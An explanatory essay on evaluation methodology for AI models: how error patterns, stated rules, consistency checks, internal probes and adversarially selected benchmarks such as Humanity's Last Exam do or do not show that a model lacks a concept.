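*The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty in research on animals and machines. Different mental processes can produce the same behaviour, so success at a problem doesn't reveal which process the subject used. The paper contrasts "success testing", which focuses on whether a subject solves the problem, with "signature testing", which looks for the pattern of errors and biases that a particular process would produce. In *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, Taylor (2015) defined a signature as a mechanism's limits, errors and biases.

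A tester can apply this to a missing concept by working out what a model without the concept might do instead, and which mistakes would follow. In stories about containers, for example, the model might name the last container mentioned. It would then answer correctly when that container is the right one, and otherwise nearly always give the same kind of wrong answer. If the model's errors on new stories fit this prediction, that is evidence that it isn't using the concept in those stories and names the last container instead.

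A matching pattern is strong evidence for a mechanism only if other mechanisms would produce a different pattern. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 language models for eight biases known from human psychology and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances. But *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns against concluding that such models think like people, because similar patterns can come from the training data or the structure of a prompt. A model that has learned from human writing could reproduce a human error without the process that causes it in people.

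### Sorting failures by type

Real models with equal scores can also fail in different ways. Vira and Harris (2026), in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, gave models 285 spatial problems, such as joining a set of points into triangles under strict rules. Without tools, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 57.6%. Another OpenAI model then sorted the failed and low-scoring attempts into five types:

- **Evasion:** The model declines the task or returns an empty answer.
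- **Misframing:** It solves a different or easier problem.
- **Overthinking:** It reasons at length without producing a usable answer.
- **Local-only:** It gets the parts right, but together they break an overall requirement.
- **Near miss:** Its answer is mostly right but fails a single check.

Evasion made up 68% of GPT-5.2's failures, while local-only errors were the most common type for Gemini. An empty answer is almost no evidence about whether a model has a spatial concept, so GPT-5.2's score is much weaker evidence of what it lacks than Gemini's identical score. When GPT-5.2 could use tools, evasion fell to 44% of its failures and local-only errors became more common.

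For the triangle problems, the labels mainly record how wrong an answer was, because the judging model had instructions to choose "local-only" if many triangles were missing or wrong and "near miss" if only a few were. A model that had no idea how to choose the triangles could also get many of them wrong, and the judging model would probably label its answer "local-only" too. To use error types as evidence about concepts, a tester needs to define them by their likely cause and check a sample by hand.

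### Consistency across related items

A model that rates "a person breathing" as plausible should also rate "a dentist breathing" as plausible, because dentists are people. If it rates one as plausible and the other as implausible, the tester can tell without an answer key that at least one rating is wrong. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, tested whether language models rate events consistently as the words become more general or more specific, and found that they did not. The experiments used RoBERTa, a model far smaller than current ones, so they are better evidence that the method works than that today's models are inconsistent.

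Comparing the pairs works only for something that holds for every member of the group, because what is plausible for people in general may be implausible for some of them. For example, "a person flying a plane" is plausible, but "a baby flying a plane" is not.

A contradiction shows that the model didn't apply the general fact in the specific case, but it could still be a slip. To check, the tester can repeat the test with other occupations and facts. If the model mostly rejects unusual phrases, such as "a notary breathing", it may be judging how often people write the phrase as a substitute for judging whether the event is plausible. If the contradictions are rare and disappear when the tester asks again, they are more likely to be slips.

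### Asking for the rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rule behind each answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about 16 simple concepts, including "inside and outside" and "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a test grid. There are ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, which the researchers count as 480 tasks.

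The researchers tested three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids either as images or as text in which a number from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. People's grids and rules came from an earlier study, in which participants saw images. The researchers then graded the rules by hand as intended, unintended or incorrect.

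In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude's rule matched it. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted all the demonstrations but was unintended because it relied on colour numbers, which were supposed to be arbitrary. It also produced the wrong test grid. The rule from o3, to remove all the smallest objects, was incorrect because it did not fit the demonstrations.

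The table shows how often each model, with a medium reasoning setting and access to Python, produced the right grid and how often it stated the intended rule. For text, the rule rates combine the study's separate figures for right and wrong grids.

| Model | Right grid, text | Intended rule, text | Right grid, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
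| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the tasks were presented as text, o3 solved about 20 percentage points more of them than Claude, but it stated the intended rule no more often. When they were presented as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. About half the times o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was wrong. The researchers attributed many failures with images to poor vision, such as misjudging the size of a grid. Counting only correct grids would therefore have underestimated how often the models recognised the concept.

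### How far to trust the stated rules

o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct answers with text, compared with about 7% for people. The size of this gap is uncertain because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, which were missing or unclear. The human figure would be about 9% if those rules were like the rest, and about 26%, nearly the same as o3's, if all of them were unintended or incorrect. That second case is unlikely but possible. The earlier study also recorded no rules for people's wrong answers, so nobody can tell how often those people found the intended rule but drew the grid incorrectly.

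People also never saw the colour numbers that some of the models' shortcuts relied on. The researchers accept that people might have used similar shortcuts if they had seen the text version. But when o3 was given images, 30% of its correct answers still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, so the text format is probably not the whole explanation. Numbers may have contributed even then, since o3 could use Python to turn an image into numbers.

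A model may also not have used the rule it stated. To check this, the researchers compared each rule with the grid that came with it, and the two matched in more than 90% of the cases the researchers could judge. This shows that the rules were related to the answers, but a model could still have produced the grid another way and generated the rule afterwards. A stronger check is to give the model a new grid on which the stated and intended rules lead to different answers. In the puzzle about top and bottom objects, the tester could make those two objects the largest, so that a model that sorts by size would remove the wrong ones.

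The rules varied between attempts too. On 48 tasks that each model tried three times, the rule received the same grade all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. Across four combinations of reasoning setting and tools, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the text tasks. A single unintended rule is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept, because the model might state the intended rule on another attempt.

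An "unintended" grade doesn't always mean that the model lacks the concept. In one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini treated a black area as outside if it was connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers consider this a stand-in for the concept of containment. But the written specification for "inside and outside" also defines "inside" by paths to the edge of the picture, so by that standard Gemini was using the concept. The grade depends on whether the tester requires the concept itself or the kind of description people tend to give, in terms of whole objects.

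Changing how a puzzle is encoded gives evidence that doesn't rely on anyone's grading. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the colour numbers with symbols such as "?" and "&" in ARC-AGI-1, an older and more varied set of grid puzzles. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They suspect that training on similar puzzles had fitted the model to the numbers. The symbols may also have been harder to process.

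Newer models have since replaced the three main ones, so the percentages can't be used to describe current systems. The differences between grids and rules are still a good reason to collect both.

### One rule, ten test inputs

A model can produce a single correct grid with a lucky or partial rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by giving each puzzle ten test inputs. The researchers wrote a program that builds puzzles from a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, it might select the objects inside a rectangle and turn them green. They used it to create 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, and reviewed all of them by hand.

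The best of the eight reasoning models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten inputs in 93.2% of the tasks but all ten in only 23.2%, so in about 70% of the tasks it solved some inputs and failed others that followed the same rule.

If every grid had the same independent chance of a slip, the model would have solved all ten inputs for only about 1% of the tasks, because

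$$0.635^{10} \approx 0.011.$$

If the model had either fully mastered or fully missed each task's rule, it would have solved all ten items in 63.5% of tasks. The real figure was lower. Failures clustered in particular tasks, but most tasks had a mixture of right and wrong answers.

A mixture of right and wrong answers could mean that the model found a partial rule that works for some inputs, or that it knew the full rule but slipped more often on complicated grids. A single wrong cell made a whole grid count as wrong, so slips could account for many of the failures. The tester can distinguish these explanations by looking at the wrong grids. Slips should leave a few wrong cells in places that vary between attempts, while a partial rule should produce the same kind of mistake whenever an input has the feature the rule gets wrong.

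An experiment with a much smaller model suggests that too few examples can also cause the problem. When Mondorf and colleagues trained this model on three examples per task, it solved all ten inputs for 2% of the tasks. With 24 examples, it solved all ten for 58.3%. Three examples may have fit several rules, only one of which worked for all ten inputs. The larger reasoning models did not get this extra training, so the experiment doesn't show how much additional examples would have helped them.

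### What internal representations can add

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' representations, the long lists of numbers a model turns text into as it reads a puzzle. They recorded these just after the model had read the third example, then measured how often two tasks with the same label had more similar representations than two tasks with different labels. The result would be 50% if the label made no difference.

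In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the figure reached 73.4% for the action that a task required, such as moving or recolouring objects, compared with 64.5% for the named concept and 57.7% for the way of selecting objects. When the researchers compared only tasks that looked alike, the figure for actions fell only slightly, to 71.6%. So the model grouped tasks more by what happened to the objects than by concepts such as "inside and outside", and visual similarity explained little of this.

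Weaker grouping by concept doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, because the model may represent "inside", for example, in a part of its activity that has little effect on the overall similarity between tasks. Mondorf and colleagues describe the link between the representations and the models' behaviour as correlational, because they did not test whether changing a representation would change an answer.

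A common way to look for a specific concept is to train a probe, a simple classifier like the one Datta and colleagues used to recover letter counts. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and it can miss information stored in a form it can't read. In research on Othello, for example, how well a probe can read the board from a model's activity depends on whether it is trained to distinguish black pieces from white or the current player's pieces from the opponent's. A stronger test is to change the model's activity and check whether its answers change as predicted, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did for the effect of "thinks" in false-belief stories.

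### The inductive-bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of what a model learns from a few new examples. Many rules can fit so few examples, and the kind of rule the model tends to learn is its inductive bias. If it has learned how a domain works, it should tend to learn rules based on the facts that matter there.

A simple case is a walker on a line with five positions. The model sees sequences of moves, such as left, right and stay, and only the walker's final position matters. The test has four steps:

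1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the model on 100 sequences with the labels of their final positions.
3. Record the labels it predicts for new sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels and compare the predictions.

A model that keeps track of position should give the same label to two sequences that end in the same place, even if the moves were different. Across the 100 repetitions, it should often give different labels to sequences that end in different places. Formally, $\phi(x)$ is the final position after sequence $x$, and $\hat{m}_D(x)$ is the label that the model predicts after training on dataset $D$. The two measures are

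$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x_i) = \hat{m}_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x_i) = \hat{m}_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big)$$

The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model needs to do well on both, because giving every sequence the same label would produce a perfect R-IB.

They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the walker's moves, then applied the test to it. Its top prediction was always a legal move, but it scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. Predicting legal moves doesn't require knowing the exact position, because the same moves are legal at all three positions between the ends. In Othello, the models tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. This is typical of a model that has learned what it needs to predict moves,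 but not the whole board.

### The orbit experiment

In the best-known use of the method, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it became extremely accurate at predicting the planets' next positions. They then used a version of the probe to test whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different physical states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

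They also trained the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor. A program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers returned a different, physically meaningless formula for the predictions on each of five samples of solar systems. One formula depended only on a cosine of a cosine of one mass. Given the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program found Newton's law every time.

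This is good evidence that the transformer had not organised what it learned around Newton's law. It is weaker evidence that the transformer used five laws of its own, because a program that fits a formula to inaccurate predictions may just be fitting the errors.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the input. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the model started training with no information about which tokens were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that its representations contained only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit became a blurred cloud. This would make it hard to work out distances and therefore forces.

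The researchers then gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. With a long history of positions, the models learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When the researchers gave them only the most recent positions, the models learned to represent forces.

These results refute the claim that transformers can't learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits, but they don't show that the original model had learned it. Its tokens probably prevented it from learning the concept. In letter counting, by contrast, tokens may hide the letters from a model that can count. An encoding problem can therefore explain why a model lacks a concept or why it fails to show one it has.

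The method is limited because the tester has to choose which concept to look for. A model that fails a test for Newton's law may have learned a different but coherent description of the same motion, as the models that fitted ellipses illustrate. The full test also requires training many copies of a model, which outsiders usually can't do with commercial systems. Vafa and colleagues tried a small substitute with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions with ten known force values and asked it to fill in the rest, without saying that the values were forces. Most results were poor, but a model that knows Newton's law could fail because it didn't recognise the numbers as forces.

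### From patterns to conclusions

Each pattern in the table makes one conclusion more likely than its rivals. The last column gives a check that could overturn it.

| Pattern of evidence | Conclusion it favours | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are scattered, and the model is often right when asked again | The model has the concept but slips | Whether the errors share a hidden feature |
| Errors occur where a simpler method would fail | The model uses that method instead of the concept | Whether the method predicts errors on new items |
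| The model returns empty or unfinished answers | None about the concept | Whether it can answer under other conditions |
| It contradicts itself on general and specific cases, even when asked again | It doesn't apply the concept reliably | Whether the general fact really holds for every specific case |
| It states the intended rule but gives the wrong answer | It recognises the concept but has trouble applying it | Whether it can explain the rule without having memorised it |
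| It gives the right answer but states an unintended rule | It may be using a shortcut | Its answers where the two rules disagree |
| It solves some inputs for a rule but not others | It has a partial rule, or slips on harder inputs | Whether the wrong answers share a pattern |
| A probe can read the concept from its internal activity, but its answers don't reflect it | It stores relevant information without using it for this task | Whether changing the activity changes the answers |
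| It predicts well, but what it learns next doesn't follow the concept | It has learned to predict without that concept | Whether it follows another coherent concept |
| It fails in all formats, its errors fit a substitute method, and it can't transfer the concept to new tasks | The concept is missing | Whether people with the concept pass the same tasks |

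## Tasks chosen because models fail them

Adversarial selection means keeping test items because one or more models got them wrong. Some researchers start with a large set of questions and discard the ones a model answers correctly. Others ask people to write questions that a model will get wrong, and let them see its answers as they write. Models score badly on both kinds of test, but much of the low score can come from how the researchers chose the items.

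### What happens when the model tries again

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 questions. The model has a 97% chance of answering each of 800 easier questions correctly, and a 62% chance on each of 200 harder ones. Its average accuracy is

$$(0.8 \times 0.97) + (0.2 \times 0.62) = 0.90.$$

The tester asks each question once and keeps only the failures. On average these will be 24 of the easier questions and 76 of the harder ones, or 100 in all. The model's recorded score on the 100 questions is 0%, because the tester threw away everything it got right. If the same model tries them again, its expected score is

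$$\frac{(24 \times 0.97) + (76 \times 0.62)}{100} \approx 0.70.$$

The questions the tester kept are harder than average, which lowers the model's true success rate from 90% to about 70%. The rest of the drop, from 70% to 0%, is bad luck, because the tester kept only questions the model failed. In a second run, the model would answer about 70% of them correctly, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

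Requiring more failures doesn't remove the problem. If the tester kept only questions that the model failed four times in a row, about four of the 1,000 would remain, and the model would still have a 62% chance of answering each one correctly. A real test may also contain questions that the model always fails, and rerunning the test is an easy way to find them.

Another model that also averages 90% on the original 1,000 questions could score very differently on the 100, depending on which questions it finds hard.

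| Questions the new model finds hard | Expected score on the 100 kept questions |
|---|---|
| The same 200 as the first model | 70% |
| 200 chosen independently of the first model's | 90% |
| 200 from among the first model's easier 800 | 95% |

Some failures disappear on a rerun and others persist. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on aircraft emergency procedures, with three runs of each task. When a model left out a step in a failed run, it carried out that step in another run of the same task 44% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

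*MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, found more persistent errors. Agents that got one version of a question wrong were 3 to 10.7 times as likely to get a second version wrong, and the paper concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors came from false beliefs, not random variation. The ratio alone doesn't establish this, since one failure can predict another just because some questions are harder than others. In the worked example, the model fails again on about 30% of the questions it failed and on 8% of those it passed, a ratio of 3.8, but it would still pass most of its failed questions on a second try.

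### Bowman and Dahl's objection

By 2021, leading models were scoring as well as people on popular tests of language understanding, even though experts could easily find simple cases the models got wrong. Some researchers responded by collecting questions that fooled a model. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that the old tests were inadequate but argued against this solution. They wrote that it guarantees current models will do badly while obscuring the abilities the test is supposed to measure. They called failures by current models "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

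One of their reasons is that adversarial selection can remove whole skills from a test. If the model used for selection handles negation well, few questions about negation will survive, and a later model that handles it badly will lose very few points. They also warn that such tests encourage researchers to build models that are different without being better. In the table above, a model with the same overall accuracy gains 25 points by making its mistakes on different questions. Bowman and Dahl add that anyone could build a test entirely from a model's errors if the model makes any.

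### Unfairness between models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects with 18 models and four sets of questions. They trained simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right. They then tested all the models on the remaining questions, and repeated this using each of the other models as the filter.

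In MNLI, one of the sets, models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after the researchers filtered it with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter. A model with the same pretrained base as the filter usually fell several places and never rose.

The researchers also looked at ANLI, for which people had written questions to fool particular models. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance on the second and third rounds, where it was the model the writers were trying to fool. Selecting questions that the model got wrong can explain such a score, but a missing concept alone can't, because a model that was merely guessing would score at about chance.

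Phang and colleagues acknowledge another, less worrying explanation for the unstable rankings, which is that a few lucky answers can reorder models when all of them are close to guessing. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, found a similar pattern in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam collection. Its designers had used a panel of models to filter questions. Most of the unusual ranking changes involved models scoring near chance or models derived from Llama-2, the model line that held half the panel's votes. Li did not establish any reversal among the panel's models and systems unrelated to them. On a coding benchmark, a panel dominated by one model line put that line's other models at only a modest disadvantage. The unfairness is therefore real, but it may be small if the panel is varied and the models score well above chance.

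Selecting questions that a model fails also raises the share of bad questions. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters kept more of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Mistakes in the answer key also become more common. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of the 1,000 questions in the worked example, and the model's answers to all 20 are marked as failures. The tester would keep those 20 and about 98 others, raising the share of questions with a wrong key from 2% to about 17%.

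### Underclaiming

Bowman (2022), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers wary of hype had begun to make misleading claims about what language systems could not do. Adversarial tests contributed to this because other papers cited the low scores without mentioning that the questions had been chosen because models failed them. Bowman calls absolute scores on such tests "meaningless" as measures of capability. People sometimes disagree about the right answer to a question, so a tester could build a set on which even a careful person would score 0%.

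Papers also cited failures by outdated models as if they applied to current ones. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that automatically adding text to reading-comprehension questions could fool leading systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 39 out of 100 on one version of the test. By 2019 another model had reached 69, yet later papers still cited the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems. Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained language models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while its successor DeBERTa scored 96%.

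A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say it understands nothing, and may ignore their warnings about bias. Understating what models can do may also lead governments and researchers to prepare too late for more capable systems. Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one.

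The rule is still useful because models now improve faster than most papers are published. For example, GPT-4 did poorly on shuffled-alphabet puzzles, but GPT-5.4 solves more than 97% of them. Using GPT-4's results to describe current models would therefore be misleading.

### Whether later benchmarks repeat the practice

Several prominent benchmarks have used adversarial selection since these criticisms appeared. The best known is *Humanity's Last Exam*, for which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. They tested each proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human review.

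Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". When they tested the models used for filtering on the finished set, the models scored only about 3% to 8%, far below the 70% in the worked example. Most of the failures seen during filtering had therefore persisted, as one would expect if the models didn't know the answers. Some may have persisted because the answer key was wrong, which a rerun alone would not reveal.

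Filtering can also give designers false confidence. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice items meant to be unanswerable from the options alone. The designers filtered the set until Claude Haiku 4.5, shown only the options, got 20.4% right. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 51.5% of the same items right from the options alone.

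### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google applied the method to questions that people find easy. They wanted questions that make a model's failure look absurd, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. They tried each candidate four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one attempt failed. They then wrote variants of each question, kept those that at least one model failed, and removed questions that were ambiguous or that too few people could answer. This left 544 questions in 136 families of four.

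Requiring only one failure in 20 attempts can select questions that models usually answer correctly. If all five models had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and their errors were independent, the question would still qualify about 46% of the time, because $1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46$.

The filtering models' results resemble those from the rerun in the worked example. On the finished set, GPT-5.5 got 84.5% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.6%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 64.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 60.0%. The comparison is loose because a question could qualify if any one of these models failed it.

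Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after they had finished collecting questions. The table lists the five best. The last column is the chance that a model correctly answers each of the four questions in a family four times.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all four tries at a question | Right on all 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
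| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

These results are useful evidence about reliability. Gemini 4 Carbon is less likely to do a simple job 16 times without a mistake than its one-try score suggests. The questions are not a random sample of everyday requests, as Kelly and colleagues point out, so ordinary failure rates are probably lower. High scores on such a set are easier to interpret than low ones, because a model that gets 97.8% right on questions that earlier models got wrong probably does at least as well on ordinary questions of the same kind.

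The 16-try standard is also strict. The people who tried the original question in each retained family were right 90.8% of the time. A person who had that accuracy on every try and made errors independently would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. The 90.8% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. Across all 315 candidates, people were right 80.3% of the time. Nobody measured how consistent people are over repeated tries, so we can't say whether the best models are less reliable than people on these tasks.

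### What the exam leaves open about concepts

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, the reason is rarely that they lack the underlying capability. Their main evidence is that the best models solved nearly every task family at least once in 16 tries. This is weak evidence, because a model that guessed with a one-in-three chance of being right would succeed at least once in 16 tries 99.8% of the time.

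The data on related questions are more persuasive. Among the 12 best models, in most families where a model failed at all, it had trouble with only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly on all six recorded attempts. A model that lacked the concept of number should have trouble with all four versions of a counting question, unless it had some other way of answering three of them.

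The best model's remaining errors are mostly on the same questions each time. GPT-6.2 Astra was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions, barely more than its score on a single try. It failed the other 2% or so, roughly 11 questions, nearly every time. Different models also tend to fail the same question in a family. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, compared with 11 on the other three questions combined. Something about it probably caused the errors, but the scores don't show what.

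Poor visual perception seems to be the main cause of wrong answers across the exam as a whole. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to it, and a second judge put the share at 72%. Visual errors would have been common anyway, since 58% of the questions include an image. But extra reasoning also helped much less with visual tasks. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from high to low reduced its 16-try score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks.

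A model's errors on images are poor evidence that it lacks a concept unless it also fails when the same scenes are described in words. The exam was designed to measure reliability and did not include text descriptions of its scenes as a control.

### How to use the failures

Adversarial selection can find real weaknesses with fewer tests. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compared ways of choosing a fifth of the tasks in a software benchmark. Choosing tasks that an AI judge rated as difficult exposed a median of 53 failures, compared with 27.4 for random choice. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt with no failures in a few tries may still fail sometimes. A model with a 97% chance of success on each try would pass ten tries in a row about 74% of the time.

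One confirmed leak is enough to refute a company's claim that its model never reveals private data, however the tester found the leak. But a claim about how often a model fails, or about whether it lacks a concept, needs items that the tester chose without regard to whether the model fails them.

In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman recommends using the failures people find to decide what to study, then having careful workers write and check a representative set of examples. The variants in Humanity's First Exam can't serve as that representative set, because each one also had to make a model fail.

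The exam does suggest hypotheses to test. In 16% of the failed cases, the error involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over, such as a key in a bunch on a ring. A tester might suspect that the model can count but has trouble separating overlapping objects, and could check this as follows:

1. Photograph 50 new sets of keys twice, once spread out and once bunched together, without looking at any model's answers.
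2. Ask people to confirm that they can count the keys in every picture.
3. Write down what each explanation predicts, a step known as preregistration.
4. Run the model on all 100 pictures and report every result, including the successes.

If the model counts the spread-out keys correctly and miscounts the bunched ones, its problem is seeing the keys. If it miscounts both, it is more plausible that the model lacks a concept of number, though the tester would still have to rule out other causes. If it counts nearly all of both correctly, the original failures were probably slips or had a cause specific to those pictures.

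In the worked example, suppose the tester forms a hypothesis about which feature makes the 200 harder questions hard, and writes 50 new questions with that feature. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer about 31 of them correctly. If the feature is irrelevant, it should answer about 45 correctly, and luck would rarely produce a gap that large. A score of 31 would therefore confirm a real weakness. But if guessing succeeds only one time in twenty, a model that lacked the concept would score far lower.

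## Replacing a test after models pass it

Researchers can protect a claim about models by replacing whole tests as well as by selecting individual questions. In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described a cycle in debates about AI. A company releases a model. A critic shows that it fails some trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require real intelligence. A larger model later succeeds at them, and the critic finds slightly harder tasks that the new model fails.

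If a critic discards each test once a model passes it, no result can count against the claim that models lack real intelligence. The critic treats a failure as support for the claim and a pass as evidence that the test was bad. The claim would survive even if it were false, so the tests are not severe.

The critic may still be right, as Alexander accepts. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, didn't keep track of conversations, so a user who typed "Hello" halfway through would get "Hello" back. A programmer could fix that fault, and then the next one, without giving the program any understanding. Testers therefore need a way to tell whether a new test corrects a bad one or only rescues a claim.

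### The search effect

A critic who tries enough tests will probably find a failure even if the model has the concept. Suppose it passes any fair test of the concept with probability 0.9. The chance that it fails at least one of 20 independent tests is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

If the critic reports only that the model failed a test, readers learn almost nothing about whether it lacks the concept. A model that lacked the concept and passed half the tests by guessing would almost certainly fail at least one of the 20, but a model that had the concept would also have a 0.88 probability of failing at least one. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1/0.88, or 1.14, which raises an undecided reader's probability that the concept is missing from 0.50 to 0.53.

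The full results would be much more informative. Suppose the model passed 18 of the tests and failed two. A model that passes 90% of tests would get exactly this result about 29% of the time, while a model that guesses would get it about once in 5,500 attempts. The result is therefore more than 1,500 times as likely from the first model as from the second, which is strong evidence that the model has the concept. A critic who published only the two failures would hide this evidence and make the model appear to lack the concept.

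The table shows how likely a critic is to find at least one failure.

| Chance of passing each test | 5 tests | 20 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

Real tests are rarely independent, so these figures are only a guide. But a failure found on the first try is much better evidence than one that took 100 tries, and readers can't tell from a published example how many tries it took.

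People can also search for successes. In 2019 *The Economist* published an interview with GPT-2, an early language model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020) that for every answer the magazine printed, it had left out four less coherent or less funny ones.

### Winograd schemas

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. They thought a machine could pass too easily by using jokes and evasions. Their test used pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big". The machine has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second.

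Levesque and colleagues included the swapped word to defeat simple tricks. A rule such as "choose the first object mentioned" gives the same answer to both sentences, so it must be wrong for one of them. They expected the pairs to be "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of text would not help much. They claimed that a machine could do better than guessing only by working out what was going on. They also warned against pairs that word associations would give away. In a sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus, for example, a machine could link "fast" to the racecar without using the rest of the sentence, so they suggested replacing the racecar with a delivery truck.

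*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how quickly scores rose. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% on 60 related pronoun problems that did not come in pairs. On the standard set of 273 sentences, the best score reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, compared with about 95% for people. By late 2021, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, models were getting about 97% on another set, roughly the same as people.

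Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, found 37 sentences in the standard set that a reader could solve by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A reader can tell that "it" is the roof because people repair roofs but don't repair fallen trees. The best version of GPT-2 in their study got 91.9% of these sentences right, compared with 65.7% of the others.

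These 37 sentences cannot explain the later scores. A model that got all of them right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a newer model that scored 89.7% on the standard set and 89.5% without the 37 sentences.

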